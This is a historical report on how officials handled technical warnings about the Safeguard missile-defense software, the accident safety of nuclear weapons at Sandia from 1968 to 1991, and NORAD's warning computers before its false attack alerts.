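Their argument started from the way programmers make large programs work. Programmers do not find every error by reading the code, so they run the program under the conditions of its use, repair it when it fails and run it again. An ABM program would be used during a nuclear attack by an enemy who would choose tactics the programmers had not foreseen. Nobody could stage such an attack, so the program would enter its first real use with whatever errors testing had missed, and there would be no time to repair it. McCracken compared it to an airline reservation system that is tested for five years on invented data and must then serve its first 20 live customers in seven seconds without a failure.

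McCracken saw little point in a system that was less than 90 percent effective. Even a defense with a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, would stop all 20 warheads in an attack only about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). But the threshold suited Sentinel's defense of cities better than Safeguard's defense of missile silos. Missing two warheads in 20 could mean two destroyed cities, whereas a silo defense is useful if it saves a fair share of the silos. Bell Laboratories' *Management and Overall Approach*, an account by Safeguard's developers, concedes that a wide range of reliability would have been acceptable for protecting Minuteman.

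The stronger part of the software argument was that a single error could make many interceptions fail together. A faulty interceptor misses one warhead, but an error in the program that assigns the interceptors could let every warhead through.

McCracken could not say how likely such an error was. He suggested a technical paper on the computing problem, but he still had to find people qualified to write it. He also listed two political objections before the technical one, which made it easier for supporters of Safeguard to treat all three as politics. Computer people had not agreed that they should speak on such matters. In the same issue William Harrison, who had worked with computers for 12 years, accepted that they should be heard on subjects such as data banks, but he doubted that a programmer at the State Department knew more about foreign policy than the electrician there. The council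 of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society, had just voted by about 17 to 4 to prepare a plan for a committee on the social implications of computing. Members of Congress encouraged McCracken, but nobody in Wiesner's old position was taking his argument to the President.

### Slayton's explanation

The historian Rebecca Slayton's *Arguments that Count* (2013) gives the fullest account of why physicists' warnings carried more weight. She traces the difference to "disciplinary repertoires," the codified knowledge and mathematical rules that experts use to frame a new problem. Science advisers in the 1950s knew that missile defense would need fast computers, but they had no accepted way to analyze the risks of computing, so they assessed radar and missiles, which they could evaluate mathematically. Advisers could speak with authority about complex software only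 decades later, after computing had become an established science.

Slayton's theory explains why two experts with equally sound warnings might get different hearings. An opponent who dislikes a physicist's politics can still check the physicist's estimate of how a balloon slows in thin air, because both accept the same equations. McCracken's readers could check his analogy only against their own experience of programs. Kanakia reports in *Who Speaks for Science?* on a talk in which Slayton said that opponents in the 1960s easily dismissed computer experts' arguments as pessimism. Computer experts in the "Star Wars" debate of the 1980s had mathematical models, more standing as scientists and more seats on Pentagon panels.

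Those changes came together, so we cannot tell from the history which one mattered most. A computer scientist on an official panel has an audience that McCracken lacked, whatever the state of the theory. Garwin gives a simpler reason why physicists left software alone. In a remark that Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes from Slayton's book, he saw no point in spending time on software when physics alone would defeat the systems. For a critic who already had a sufficient objection, a second one that was harder to prove added little. Slayton's account better explains why the advisers had approved Zeus's data processing, which Garwin's reason does not address.

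Reviewers mostly accept Slayton's thesis and argue about what it leaves out. Webber, a British physicist, finds the idea of a repertoire useful for exposing the pretense that science is objective on highly political questions, but regrets that Slayton uses only American sources and says little about funding and lobbying. Strategic Studies Quarterly's reviewer, an Air Force officer, wanted more on the physics, which he thinks might have won over people who doubt that missile defense can work. *Arguments that Count*, a review by the political scientist Cimbala (2014), draws out Slayton's distinction between physical and information systems. Missile defenses since the Cold War face fewer missiles, which makes the physical problem easier, but the missiles come from more places and less predictably, which makes the programs harder to write.

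### The Operations Research Society's verdict

Although the physicists could rely on accepted rules of calculation, their numbers were still disputed. In November 1969 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist and leading advocate of Safeguard, wrote to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members apply mathematics to decisions such as how to allocate weapons. He asked it to examine the professional conduct of participants in the Safeguard debate. Wiesner, Rathjens and the physicist Steven Weinberg, all at MIT and none of them a member, refused to take part. In September 1971 the society filled an issue of its journal with guidelines for professional practice and a 63-page critique of the 1969 debate.

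The committee faulted both sides, but it criticized the opponents of Safeguard more. Among other things, it found that the MIT critics had counted the cost of all 12 sites as the cost of defending Minuteman, and that Wiesner had wrongly claimed that he, unlike Foster, was using the Pentagon's official figure for the chance of destroying a silo.

Much of the dispute concerned how many Minuteman missiles would survive a first strike, and especially whether Soviet crews could "reprogram", meaning send a spare missile to replace one that failed. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,250 warheads attack 1,000 silos, that 80 percent of them work, and that a working warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo. If crews assign targets in advance, 250 silos get two warheads and the other 750 get one. Each warhead has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of destroying its silo, so about 230 Minutemen survive.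 If crews can replace every failure, each silo gets one working warhead and only about 100 survive. Garwin thought the computing and communications needed for reprogramming were too complex for a Soviet planner to rely on. Hoeber and McGarvey answered that Wohlstetter had reached nearly the same result with smaller, more numerous warheads and no reprogramming, and that his opponents had never dealt with that calculation.

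They also accused the critics of changing their assumptions about the enemy. The critics were said to assume that the SS-9 had three warheads and poor guidance when they argued that Minuteman was safe, but that it could carry many warheads of the newest kind when they argued that Safeguard would fail. The complaint is fair where testimony did not state its assumptions. It is weaker against Garwin's argument that Safeguard would be useful only against a narrow range of threats, because that argument has to consider both a weak threat that makes Safeguard unnecessary and a strong one that defeats it.

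The committee's rule for settling such debates was more troubling, because it put nearly the whole burden of proof on the people giving the warning. Supporters of the ABM had to show that it was desirable in some reasonable set of future circumstances, while opponents had to show that it was undesirable in all of them. Garwin pointed out that insurance is also worth having in some futures, but a buyer still asks what it costs and how likely those futures are. Stanley La Vallee, who largely supported the committee's work, said that by the same logic any drug that helped one kind of patient would have to go on sale, because nobody could show that it was bad for everyone. Sandia's later practice in weapon safety put the burden of proof on the designers.

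Philip Morse, the society's first president, dissociated himself from the report and questioned the value of the calculations. He had directed the Navy's operations research in the Second World War and learned that designers' estimates of their weapons were usually too high by a factor of three, and that predictions could be wrong by as much as a factor of ten until combat supplied data. In peacetime nobody had such data. He thought it unscientific to argue about errors of 5 or 25 percent in missile vulnerability when the inputs were guesses. His objection also limits Slayton's thesis. Physicists agreed on how to calculate, but they had no agreed figures for Soviet accuracy or reliability, so their testimony on those points rested on judgment, much as McCracken's did.

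Other correspondents in *Reactions to the Guidelines* defended the inquiry. Paul Gottfried argued that scientists who rely on their professional reputations before Congress should expect review by their peers, because hearing testimony is not refereed. Hugh Miser, the journal's editor, wrote that no critic had shown a finding to be wrong. The replies in the collection mostly support him on the narrow points examined. But York, former Eisenhower science adviser George Kistiakowsky, and former intelligence official Herbert Scoville observed that the committee had never examined whether the country needed Safeguard or whether it would work. At the end of its report, the committee conceded that the administration had avoided the basic question of how easily an enemy could counter the defense. None of the 19 published letters discussed Safeguard's software.

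Five of the society's 13 council members had opposed a professional body passing judgment on individuals. The White House quickly used the report. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counselor to Nixon, wrote to the society's president that the society had "performed a magnificent service", and Senator Henry Jackson, Safeguard's strongest supporter in Congress, had the whole critique printed in the Congressional Record. The three MIT critics kept their positions, and Wiesner had just become the university's president, but the episode showed other scientists the risks of opposing a weapon in public.

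### The treaty and the North Dakota site

By then the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on missile defense. The treaty they signed in May 1972 allowed each country two sites, with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The United States kept the one it was building near the Minuteman fields of Grand Forks, North Dakota. The site became fully operational on October 1, 1975. The House of Representatives voted the next day to close it, and the Army shut it down early in 1976, although the Air Force kept one of its radars for early warning.

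Soviet missiles with multiple warheads could easily exhaust 100 interceptors, roughly as the physicists had predicted. The physicists' influence on the outcome is harder to establish than for Zeus. They lost the 1969 vote, and Nixon's officials said Safeguard had given the administration something to trade in the negotiations. But the public fight, which brought the Senate to a tie, also made a large deployment politically doubtful, so the critics probably helped make a treaty limit attractive.

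The software turned out better than the computer professionals might have expected. Bell Laboratories reported that it had completed the system on schedule and to specification, and considered this significant because critics had said it could not be done. Development was difficult, though. The project put only about 7 percent of its resources into writing requirements. One of the two radar types had major software problems because the engineers never built a prototype to check a complete set of requirements. Operators' consoles had features that went unused, some because programming them would have taken more effort than the project could spare. Bell's managers thought software development would have failed without strict control over changes.

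The programmers did finish, so predictions that they never would were wrong. McCracken, however, had predicted that nobody could test the finished system under operating conditions, and Bell's account does not contradict him. Bell's engineers praised the Kwajalein trials because the carefully controlled environment gave them better data for design than trials against the expected threat alone would have. The site closed without ever facing an enemy attack, whose conditions the engineers could not have controlled.

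### Wilson's objection

Wilson's *Strange Stability* (2025) has since questioned the story of independent scientists restraining the arms race. Wilson argues that prominent advisers, whom he calls "R&D elites", resisted the deployment of particular weapons while defending constant research on new ones, and that many had undisclosed ties to the firms and laboratories that did the research. In Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, he says they also dismissed disarmament as unrealistic. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* (2025) summarizes his charge that the scientists who warned the public also developed weapons for private companies and federally funded projects.

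Nike-Zeus fits this reading well. The advisers who opposed production accepted a large development program, and Nike-X followed. In the Safeguard debate, Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who testified against the system, said a cheaper defense designed specifically for silos was possible, so he too was offering a different weapon. The 1972 treaty let both countries keep developing fixed, ground-based defenses.

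Other evidence fits less well. Production contracts are usually worth far more than research contracts, so an adviser who wanted to enrich the missile builders had good reason to support Sentinel. Garwin also recommended measures that needed little new hardware, such as the ability to launch Minuteman on verified warning of an attack. Hoeber and McGarvey called this reckless because a false alert might start a war. In Wilson's account, as described in Matias's (2026) essay on the book, *Strange Stability*, Bethe and Garwin submitted a draft of their 1968 article in favor of the weapon, and the editors of Scientific American steered them into opposing it. But Garwin had argued in the New York Times in October 1967 that the country need not spend money that year on an ABM defense of Minuteman. Hoeber and McGarvey, who disagreed with him, described him as a public opponent of Sentinel. Both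 accounts could be true if he accepted a thin defense against China but rejected the defense of silos.

The contracts help explain who got a hearing, though they do not affect the argument about decoys, which depends on air resistance and radar. Long service to the Pentagon and its contractors gave Garwin and Wiesner the access and classified knowledge that made officials listen. It may also have led them to object to the weapon under debate rather than to weapons research as a whole. McCracken had no such ties, and two years after his letter the experts were still arguing about Safeguard without mentioning its software.

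## The Sandia engineers and weapons that might detonate by accident, 1968–1991

In the 1970s, Sandia engineers warned that American bombs might detonate in a fire. They could show charred parts that their own laboratory had designed, whereas McCracken had no failed system to show when he warned about missile defense software. Even so, the Defense Department kept one of the weapons the engineers had named on bomber alert for another 16 years.

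### Three bomber crashes

In January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. One came down by parachute with little damage. The other broke apart when it hit the ground, and crews who dug 50 feet into waterlogged farmland never found one part, which contained uranium. Neither bomb exploded. Sidney Drell, the physicist who had reviewed Safeguard, later said that a single switch, which happened to stay off, had prevented a full nuclear detonation. Charles Burks, a Sandia engineer, counted about thirty incidents in which switches of that kind had operated by accident.

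Sandia had already designed a repair. According to Stevens, it would have improved the bomb's response to such a crash, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. After the accident, bombs of that type went into storage until technicians had finished the work. Officials had accepted the warning before the accident but did not finish acting on it until afterward. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether the services installed safety repairs on time.

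In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. On January 21, 1968, another B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and the explosive in all four of its bombs detonated. The Strategic Air Command had cut back its flights with live weapons after Palomares, and it ended them after Thule.

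The design of the bombs helps explain why neither crash caused a nuclear explosion. The high explosive around the fissile core has to detonate at several points at once to squeeze the core evenly and set it off. If a crash detonates the explosive at a single point, the blast tends to blow the core apart. Designers understood that the chance of a nuclear yield in such an accident should be no more than one in a million. But in the late 1960s weapon scientists put it at about 1 in 1,000 if the explosion started at one particular point. They could still meet the limit on paper by multiplying that figure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that an accident would start the explosion exactly there. The Defense Department's 1968 definition ruled this out by applying the limit to a detonation that starts at any one point. Stevens thought the episode illustrated a basic weakness of multiplying uncertain probabilities,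 which the Fletcher committee had also criticized in the Minuteman figures.

The Goldsboro accident raised a danger that one-point safety does not prevent. A damaged electrical system could arm a bomb and fire its detonators in the normal way, setting off the explosive at every point at once.

### The criteria of 1968

The military's requirement for the electrical system was also one in a million, but it did not specify whether this meant per weapon or per accident. Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who would later overrule the Navy on Polaris, worried about how the public might read it. If it applied to each weapon, the risks added up, as in Iklé's argument, to about 1 in 100 for a stockpile of 10,000, which no official could accept. Sandia's designers told Walske that they had meant one in a million per accident. On March 14, 1968, he made that the limit for accidents and set the one-in-a-billion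 limit for a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, which lowers the risk for 10,000 weapons to 1 in 100,000. He also set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the period between a missile's launch and its final arming signal.

Walske wrote that he did not expect the standards to add to the time or cost of developing weapons. But the standards covered only future weapons, and the thousands already in service had not been designed to meet them.

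The pressure for better safety inside Sandia came from Tom Brumleve, a staff engineer at its Livermore site. In an internal memorandum, "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", he pointed out that far more of the laboratory's staff assessed whether weapons would work than whether they were safe. Managers recalled the memorandum and kept a single copy. Don Cotter, a senior Sandia manager, told him to support his views with specific cases. Brumleve rewrote the paper around one case, but his department manager, Robert Peurifoy, who later led the campaign to repair the stockpile, refused to publish it because managers thought the case did not support the conclusions.

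Jack Howard, a Sandia vice president who had dealt with the aftermath of Palomares for the Pentagon, circulated the paper to selected reviewers anyway. In February 1968 he called a management review of nuclear safety, which Stevens believes was the laboratory's first, and Brumleve was the only staff engineer he invited. That July Howard gave Stevens a new safety department. Stevens understood that Howard would break up the group if it did not make weapons safer by orders of magnitude within about two years.

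### What heat does to a circuit board

Stevens's department first looked into calculating the risk of an accidental detonation. To avoid using secret drawings, the analysts programmed a computer with the wiring of an imaginary electric kitchen stove, which they considered roughly as complicated as the switching in an early nuclear weapon. They wanted to find every combination of faults that could turn the stove on by accident, but there were far too many to analyze. Meanwhile, Pentagon contractors were claiming tiny accident probabilities, such as 10^−11, although nobody had the failure data to support them.

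From 1969 to 1971, Stan Spray, who led the department's design group, and Sandia's materials specialists heated bare materials such as the plastic coating on copper wire. They then tested circuit boards sealed in plastic, as in a real weapon. Plastic insulation is organic, so when it gets hot without enough oxygen to burn away, it turns permanently to char, which conducts electricity. Every combination of board and plastic they tested developed short circuits within a certain range of temperatures and heating times.

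An open safety switch is meant to keep power from reaching the part that arms the bomb. But if the plastic between the wires on either side of the switch chars, current can flow from one wire to the other and bypass the switch even though it is still open. Spray later recalled that designers had assumed burned circuits would short harmlessly to ground, but his tests showed that nobody could predict where the current would go.

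One test sent a very high current through a type of circuit board that Sandia had just put into the nuclear version of the Walleye guided bomb. The current charred the board and splattered metal, connecting circuits that should have been separate. Sandia urged the government to stop production and recall the finished weapons, and engineers added fuses to block such currents. Sandia had to admit a fault in its own design, but only about five weapons needed fixing.

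### Strong links, weak links and a signal unlike any other

Sandia's engineers could not predict how a whole weapon would behave in a fire, so they tried to make a few parts of it predictable. Stevens's staff had worked out this method by mid-1969 and briefed the Defense Department on it by late 1970. The approach later became known as enhanced nuclear detonation safety.

- **Isolation.** A barrier surrounds the parts that fire the detonators and keeps electricity out. Power can enter only through strong links, which are switches rugged enough to stay open through severe heat and impact.
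- **A unique arming signal.** The old safety switch closed when it received 28 volts of direct current, which stray current in an aircraft might supply. A strong link closes only on a particular pattern of pulses that no fire, lightning strike or wiring fault is likely to imitate. If a pattern had 24 pulses, each of two possible kinds, there would be 2^24, or about 17 million, different patterns.
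- **Weak links.** Some part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, such as a component that stores the firing energy, sits inside the barrier and fails at a lower temperature than the strong links do.

In a fire, the weak link fails while the strong links are still keeping power out, so stray current can no longer detonate the weapon once the barrier gives way. The engineers must know the order in which these parts fail, which they can test on the parts themselves, but they don't need to know what happens to the rest of the wiring.

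These devices do not stop the high explosive from burning or going off and spreading plutonium, as happened at Palomares and Thule. Sandia first studied a bomb with a hardened, insulated case, but the Air Force was unlikely to want it because it would have been several inches wider and proportionately heavier. In April 1972 a joint Sandia and Los Alamos group recommended insensitive high explosive instead, which is much harder to set off by impact or fire.

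### The Fowler letter

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and read the accident reports. By the end of the year he had concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk, and he proposed putting the new devices into the older bombs. His superior, Glenn Fowler, agreed. On February 1, 1974, one of their engineers presented the plan to Sandia's top managers.

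According to Stevens, the managers' reactions ranged from indifference to direct opposition, led by Tom Cook, who ran the Livermore site, and Al Narath, who ran research. They argued that asking for repairs would suggest that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. Howard, who had set up the safety department, apparently said nothing.

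In April Fowler and Peurifoy briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who ran military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission. Graves took no action. Fowler then signed the letter of November 15, 1974, which proposed that over the next ten years the government repair or retire seven types of weapon and replace four with newer types already planned. In the meantime, he wanted officials to tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk and to limit alert duty with these weapons to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

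Peurifoy later said that Fowler's letter had destroyed "plausible deniability". After an accident, investigators would find the letter, with its date and list of weapons, and officials could not claim that the warning had been vague, as they could after a briefing. Some in the Pentagon called it the "Halloween letter" because it shocked Cotter, by then the Defense Department's senior nuclear weapons official. Cotter and Graves visited Sandia, where Spray showed them burned and crushed parts from tests and real accidents. Stevens had heard that they reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason".

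Not everyone in Cotter's office was hostile. His executive secretary, Colonel Richard Brodie, soon had insensitive explosive made mandatory for the B77, the only new weapon then in development. Brodie later retired from the Air Force and joined Sandia.

Officials responded with a joint study of the whole stockpile in 1975 and 1976, carried out by teams from each military service and the laboratories. Stevens saw such studies mostly as delay, but he called the teams' technical work remarkably good. They rated every weapon against the same standard and agreed with Sandia that older parts would behave unpredictably in a severe accident. From then on, opponents were disputing the findings of the services' own specialists as well as Sandia's.

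Spray kept giving what became known as the "burned board" briefing. Stevens counted about 245 briefings by mid-1985, to some 2,200 people, about 800 of them from outside Sandia. By 1990 the total audience had reached about 5,000. Some were officials from the services, the Pentagon and Congress, and the rest worked at Sandia, including people who were designing the next weapons.

### Safer new weapons, unchanged old ones

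The campaign succeeded with new weapons much earlier than with old ones. By 1972 the new safety system was Sandia's standard design approach. According to Eric Schlosser, a journalist who interviewed Peurifoy and Stevens at length, Peurifoy refused to sign the release of any new bomb or warhead without it. A new version of the B61 bomb with the system reached production in 1977. Bombs that also had insensitive explosive followed in 1979, and the first such missile warhead in 1981. The armed services accepted these devices because they came with weapons they wanted anyway.

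The Air Force could still bypass one of the two safety devices on the new B61 bomb. It had required an external switch for this because the F-4 fighter had no equipment for sending the unique signal in flight. It planned to set the switch to bypass when crews loaded the bomb, so aircraft would stand on alert with only one device working. Stray voltages had reached bombs on F-4s at least five times in four years, and one had operated a bomb's safety component. When Sandia objected in December 1977, officials at the Department of Energy, which had taken over the weapons laboratories that year, told the lab to stop writing directly to headquarters. A joint review at a base in West Germany later approved the Air Force's rules. The Sandia member thought crews could wait until just before takeoff to use the bypass, but nobody took the disagreement further, partly because the F-4 would soon be taken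 off the mission.

In 1977 Brodie drew up a schedule, within the capacity of the nuclear weapons factories, for repairing, retiring and replacing weapons already in service. In March 1979 the Defense Department endorsed the goal in principle. It accepted two of the proposed repair programs, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and excluded 17. It also said repairs must not interfere with the production of new weapons. In the end only three repair programs went ahead, although early retirements and changes in deployment met the goals for six systems. In April 1980 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told a House committee that the budget did not include the money requested for the program. By the standard used in this report, officials had adopted much of the warning in form only.

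### Two accidents in one week

On September 15, 1980, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore laboratory, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl. On September 18, fuel leaked from a Titan II missile in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and early the next morning the missile exploded. The blast killed an airman, injured 21 people and threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

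That winter Peurifoy briefed Major General Howard Leaf, the Air Force's inspector general, who asked an outside consultant, Harold Smith, to check Sandia's claim that older weapons were unpredictable in a fire. Smith concluded that they were quite predictable. He reasoned that burned circuits would short to ground in so many places that no power could reach the dangerous parts, so a fire would disable the weapon without making it unsafe.

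Stevens called this "incredibly naïve". Smith may have described the most likely outcome correctly, but the standard allowed only one detonation in a million accidents, so engineers also had to rule out nearly all of the unlikely outcomes, some of which Spray's boards showed. Schlosser reports that Smith nevertheless urged the Air Force to speed up repairs to the B28 bomb and take extraordinary precautions against fire in the meantime, and that the Air Force did neither. Stevens disagrees about the precautions, crediting Leaf with changes to firefighting at SAC's bases and to the way B-52 crews started their engines.

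### The case against repairs

Cost was a serious objection to the repairs. Peurifoy estimated about $100,000 per weapon, and the White House budget office estimated that repairing the Air Force's two most widely used bombs would cost $360 million. The Defense Nuclear Agency, which advised the Pentagon on nuclear weapons, warned that the repairs would probably take money from future weapons. Repairs to the B28 began in 1984 but stopped a year later when the money ran out.

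Replacing a weapon also seemed a better use of money than repairing it, because a new bomb would be safer and more capable. This plan worked for several systems, but new weapons can be delayed or cancelled. The government cancelled the B77 in December 1977 because it cost too much, and the bombs it would have replaced stayed in service. The Livermore laboratory blamed the B77's cost on Sandia's safety system, but later reviews attributed it to the many new technologies in the design.

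Military commanders also had reason to think the danger had fallen. The crashes at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule had happened on flights that SAC no longer made, and more than twelve years passed between Thule and the next accident of comparable seriousness. Commanders had to be able to respond to a Soviet attack within minutes, and each weapon at a repair depot was one fewer on alert. They could not check how likely a fire was to set off a bomb, and Sandia would not give them a figure. Stevens and a colleague at Livermore had agreed not to assign probabilities in safety analyses because they had no data to support them. Their reason was sound, but their decision left budget officials with no way to compare the repairs with other uses of the money.

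Commanders also had reason to ask whether a new safety device would make a weapon less likely to work. In the 1960s, a safety mechanism that Livermore had added to the W47, a submarine missile warhead, proved so unreliable that the Navy had almost no confidence the warheads would work. Four years of repairs did not solve the problem, and the laboratory had to replace all the warheads.

### How the SRAM-A came off alert

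In 1988 SAC was still loading about a thousand Short-Range Attack Missiles (SRAM-As) onto bombers on alert. Their nuclear warhead, the W69, was among the weapons listed in Fowler's letter. That February Peurifoy, now a vice president, wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of weapons programs at the Department of Energy, to invite the Nuclear Weapons Council for a briefing, but got no reply. In March Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the department's undersecretary, Joseph Salgado, who agreed that it was serious and said that somebody should already have told both Secretaries. He referred Welber back to Wade.

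An outside panel took up the question that year as part of a review of how the Department of Energy managed weapon safety. The department had hired Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who had worked in the White House under Nixon and Ford, to do the review. Peurifoy served as the panel's technical adviser, and the SRAM-A became its main example. The panel concluded that "attention to safety has waned" and called the potential for a nuclear weapon accident unacceptably high. Moe briefed officials across the two departments, but by his own account nothing much happened.

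Welber signed one more letter before he retired in the spring of 1989. His staff had addressed the draft to Salgado, but to avoid damaging relations with the office directly above him, Welber softened the wording and sent it to Wade, who did not answer.

On April 26, 1989, Senator John Glenn visited Sandia. In a half-hour meeting, Peurifoy showed him a photograph of the Grand Forks fire, a list of officials who had already heard the safety briefing, and Moe's findings. Glenn asked what the new Secretary of Energy, Admiral James Watkins, thought. Peurifoy said Watkins didn't know about the problem. Glenn was about to travel with Watkins and promised to raise it with him.

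Watkins sent for Moe, who wanted Peurifoy to come with him. Peurifoy was on vacation in Texas, and Sandia's executive vice president refused to approve the trip. Narath, who had opposed the repairs in 1974 and was now Sandia's president, wanted Peurifoy at a management meeting that day, but after some discussion he let him go. According to Moe, Watkins was horrified, said an accident would embarrass the President, and promised to speak to Secretary of Defense Cheney.

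The Pentagon responded with a special study. Robert Barker, the Defense Department official who wrote its terms, required numerical estimates of the risk. Sandia had argued for 20 years that nobody could properly produce such estimates. The Department of Energy's member of a joint safety group had already dissented, judging the SRAM-A missile unsafe without giving a number. When Sandia staff tried to include the missile in the annual safety report to the President, junior officers in both departments resisted. Officials told the Washington Post that the dispute had delayed the report by more than three months.

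In the spring of 1990 members of Congress questioned the directors of the three laboratories about the missile, and all three expressed concern. On May 25 the Post's R. Jeffrey Smith reported that the Defense Department had decided to keep it on alert. In June Cheney ordered the missiles off the bombers until the study was complete, and the House Armed Services Committee appointed its own panel of physicists. The study came out in July and found the missile's safety inadequate, even though it used the numerical method Barker had insisted on. Cheney made the withdrawal permanent in December.

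### What moved the decision

Sandia's technical case had changed little since 1974, but it now had a new audience. After years in which officials in the weapons programs had passed the warning among themselves, Glenn could take it straight to Watkins, a cabinet secretary who had no part in the earlier decisions. Watkins became the sponsor that Fowler had lacked. His private talks with Cheney led to a study, but the missiles stayed on the bombers for about another year. Cheney acted within weeks of the Post's article, so publicity probably determined the timing. Stevens attributes the outcome to personal commitment, perseverance, knowledge of the system, luck and a leak to the press. He rejects the common belief that the laboratory directors forced the issue, since by the accounts he had heard, the questions in Congress caught them unprepared.

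The end of the Cold War made the decision easier. The Berlin Wall had fallen in November 1989, the risk of a surprise attack was receding, and the Air Force was already preparing to retire its remaining unrepaired weapons. In September 1991 President Bush took all strategic bombers off alert, so the campaign's final success may have ended the danger only about 15 months sooner than it would have ended anyway. But easing tensions did not decide the matter alone, because the Pentagon was still arguing for keeping the missile on alert six months after the Wall fell. The campaign had a larger and more certain influence on the weapons that began entering service in 1977, long before the Cold War ended.

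It is harder to say whether the engineers could have won sooner. Moe, who worked on nuclear weapons in the White House in the early 1970s, later said he could not remember anyone from Sandia bringing him the problem. He said he would have told his superiors if he had heard that a damaged weapon's behavior was unpredictable. Fowler and Peurifoy had taken the problem no higher than Graves and Cotter, the officials responsible for the stockpile, and Peurifoy told Schlosser that he wished he had been braver. Peurifoy kept his job, although he apparently received a poor performance rating in 1989. Moe's campaigning seems to have displeased his firm's military customers, and he left the firm to take a graduate degree.

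The House panel consisted of Drell, the laser pioneer Charles Townes and John Foster. Drell had disputed Foster's account of outside advice on Safeguard in 1969. In December 1990 the panel reported that serious safety problems had gone unattended for at least a decade. Drell told Congress that people inside the laboratories had tried to draw attention to the danger but had "no effective way to pull that concern up to the top". The panel recommended the new electrical safety system and insensitive explosive for the whole stockpile.

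The recommended switches were easier to adopt than the recommended explosive. Engineers could replace a weapon's switches and test them on a bench, but a new explosive changes how the core is compressed, and designers normally confirmed such a change with a nuclear test. Opponents of further redesign could therefore argue that a safer warhead might be less reliable, and they could cite the W47 as a precedent. The W76 and W88, the main warheads on American submarine missiles, entered service with conventional high explosive.

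## False attack alerts at NORAD and the warnings before them, 1970–1986

Sandia's engineers feared that a weapon might go off without anybody deciding to fire it. Missile warning computers created another danger. Officials might fire in response to a false alert, which is a report of an attack that is not happening. Faults in the computers of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint command of the United States and Canada, sent three false alerts to American nuclear forces between November 1979 and June 1980. NORAD's commanders and GAO's auditors had complained for years, mostly that the computers lacked capacity and had too many managers.

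### How the warning system worked

From 1966 NORAD ran its command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Radars and satellites sent their signals there, and a group of computers called the 427M system turned them into warnings for other headquarters. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes the system's three parts. One handled all messages in and out, another processed the warning data, and the third tracked satellites and other objects in space. Together they had 84 computers and more than 10 million program instructions.

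Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' notice of missiles launched from Soviet territory, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive within a few minutes. The sensors that watched for submarine missiles therefore reported directly to SAC headquarters, the Pentagon's command center and its backup, as well as to NORAD, according to Pearson's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (2000). Officers at those three sites could compare NORAD's account of an attack with the sensor data.

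The satellites also picked up fires, gas explosions and reflected sunlight, so officers had a routine for checking doubtful signals. Duty officers first compared their data in a missile display conference. If a threat still seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders, and the forces could start protecting themselves. The last step, a missile attack conference, would include the President. From January 1979 through June 1980, officers held 3,703 missile display conferences, almost seven a day. They held four or five threat assessment conferences, depending on the account, and no missile attack conferences.

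### The standard computers

In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff began a program to give all the major commands the same kind of computer, because the services had bought equipment that did not work together and had run into trouble in joint operations. The computers would serve the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS). GAO's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (1979) describes it as the system through which the President and the Secretary of Defense would receive warnings and direct the forces.

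NORAD concluded that the planned computers would not be adequate for its work, according to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981). The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs overruled it, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird made the standard computers a condition of approving the 427M program.

Honeywell had written the standard software for its machines to work through jobs in a queue, known as batch processing, but a warning computer has to handle each signal as it arrives. NORAD's programmers had to write complicated extra routines to make the software do this, which cost nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of the command's software resources. The machines still lacked capacity, and NORAD had to postpone 49 specific warning requirements indefinitely. It had asked for a large scientific computer to track objects in space, but it got another Honeywell and had to use less accurate methods for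 most of the 4,000 or so objects it followed.

### Who managed the program

The Air Force ran the 427M program from a base in Massachusetts. NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for the program office, or at least its manager, to move to Colorado Springs, near the mountain. In 1975 the Air Force moved program management to Colorado but left control of the contracts in Massachusetts. Eight contractors answered to four Air Force offices, only one of which was at NORAD.

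In April 1977 an independent Air Force group reviewed the program at the commander's request and recommended a single contracting manager. The Massachusetts office rejected the idea. That June NORAD signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that in effect duplicated one the Massachusetts office already had with the same company.

Officials could treat a request to move an office as an administrative matter and refuse it without deciding whether the computers would work, because such a request does not sound like a warning that a system may fail.

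### John Bradley's letter

John Bradley, an electronics engineer at the Defense Communications Agency, warned about the same family of computers from a much weaker position. The agency was developing a network to connect the standard computers at different commands. According to Judge Widener's appeals court opinion in Bradley's later lawsuit, the agency had assigned him to prepare a report for the Joint Chiefs.

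The prototype network had done badly in tests in the fall of 1976, and several commands called its reliability a critical problem. In March 1977 the Joint Chiefs used it in an exercise called Prime Target 77. Four commands tried to use it 772 times, and 477 of those attempts, about 62 percent, failed because of hardware or software faults. At Readiness Command in Florida, 247 of 290 attempts failed.

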